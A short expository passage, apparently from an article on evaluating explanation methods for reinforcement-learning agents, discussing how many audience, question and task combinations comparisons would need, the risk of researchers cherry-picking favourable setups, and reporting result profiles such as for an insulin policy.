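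Comparing methods for one audience, question and task gives a result for only that combination. If reward bars help developers find a fault faster in one task, the bars may not help in a video game, and nurses may not be able to use them at all. Covering six audiences, five questions and ten tasks would take 300 comparisons. With four methods in each and 50 people per method, researchers would need 60,000 participants. They will have to leave most combinations untested and infer the results from similar cases, and those inferences could be wrong. Rachum and colleagues expect the ranking of methods to change even between faults in the same benchmark.

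Researchers could also search for a combination of audience, question, task and any weights that makes their own method win. They can guard against this by publishing these choices before they collect data and by reporting the combinations in which their method lost.

A narrow comparison still gives the best evidence for a particular decision, and researchers can report a profile within it. For the developers of the insulin policy, the profile might include how many found the fault, how long they took and how many were confident in a wrong diagnosis. A company could then decide whether a faster method is worth a few more wrong diagnoses, which is still a value judgement.
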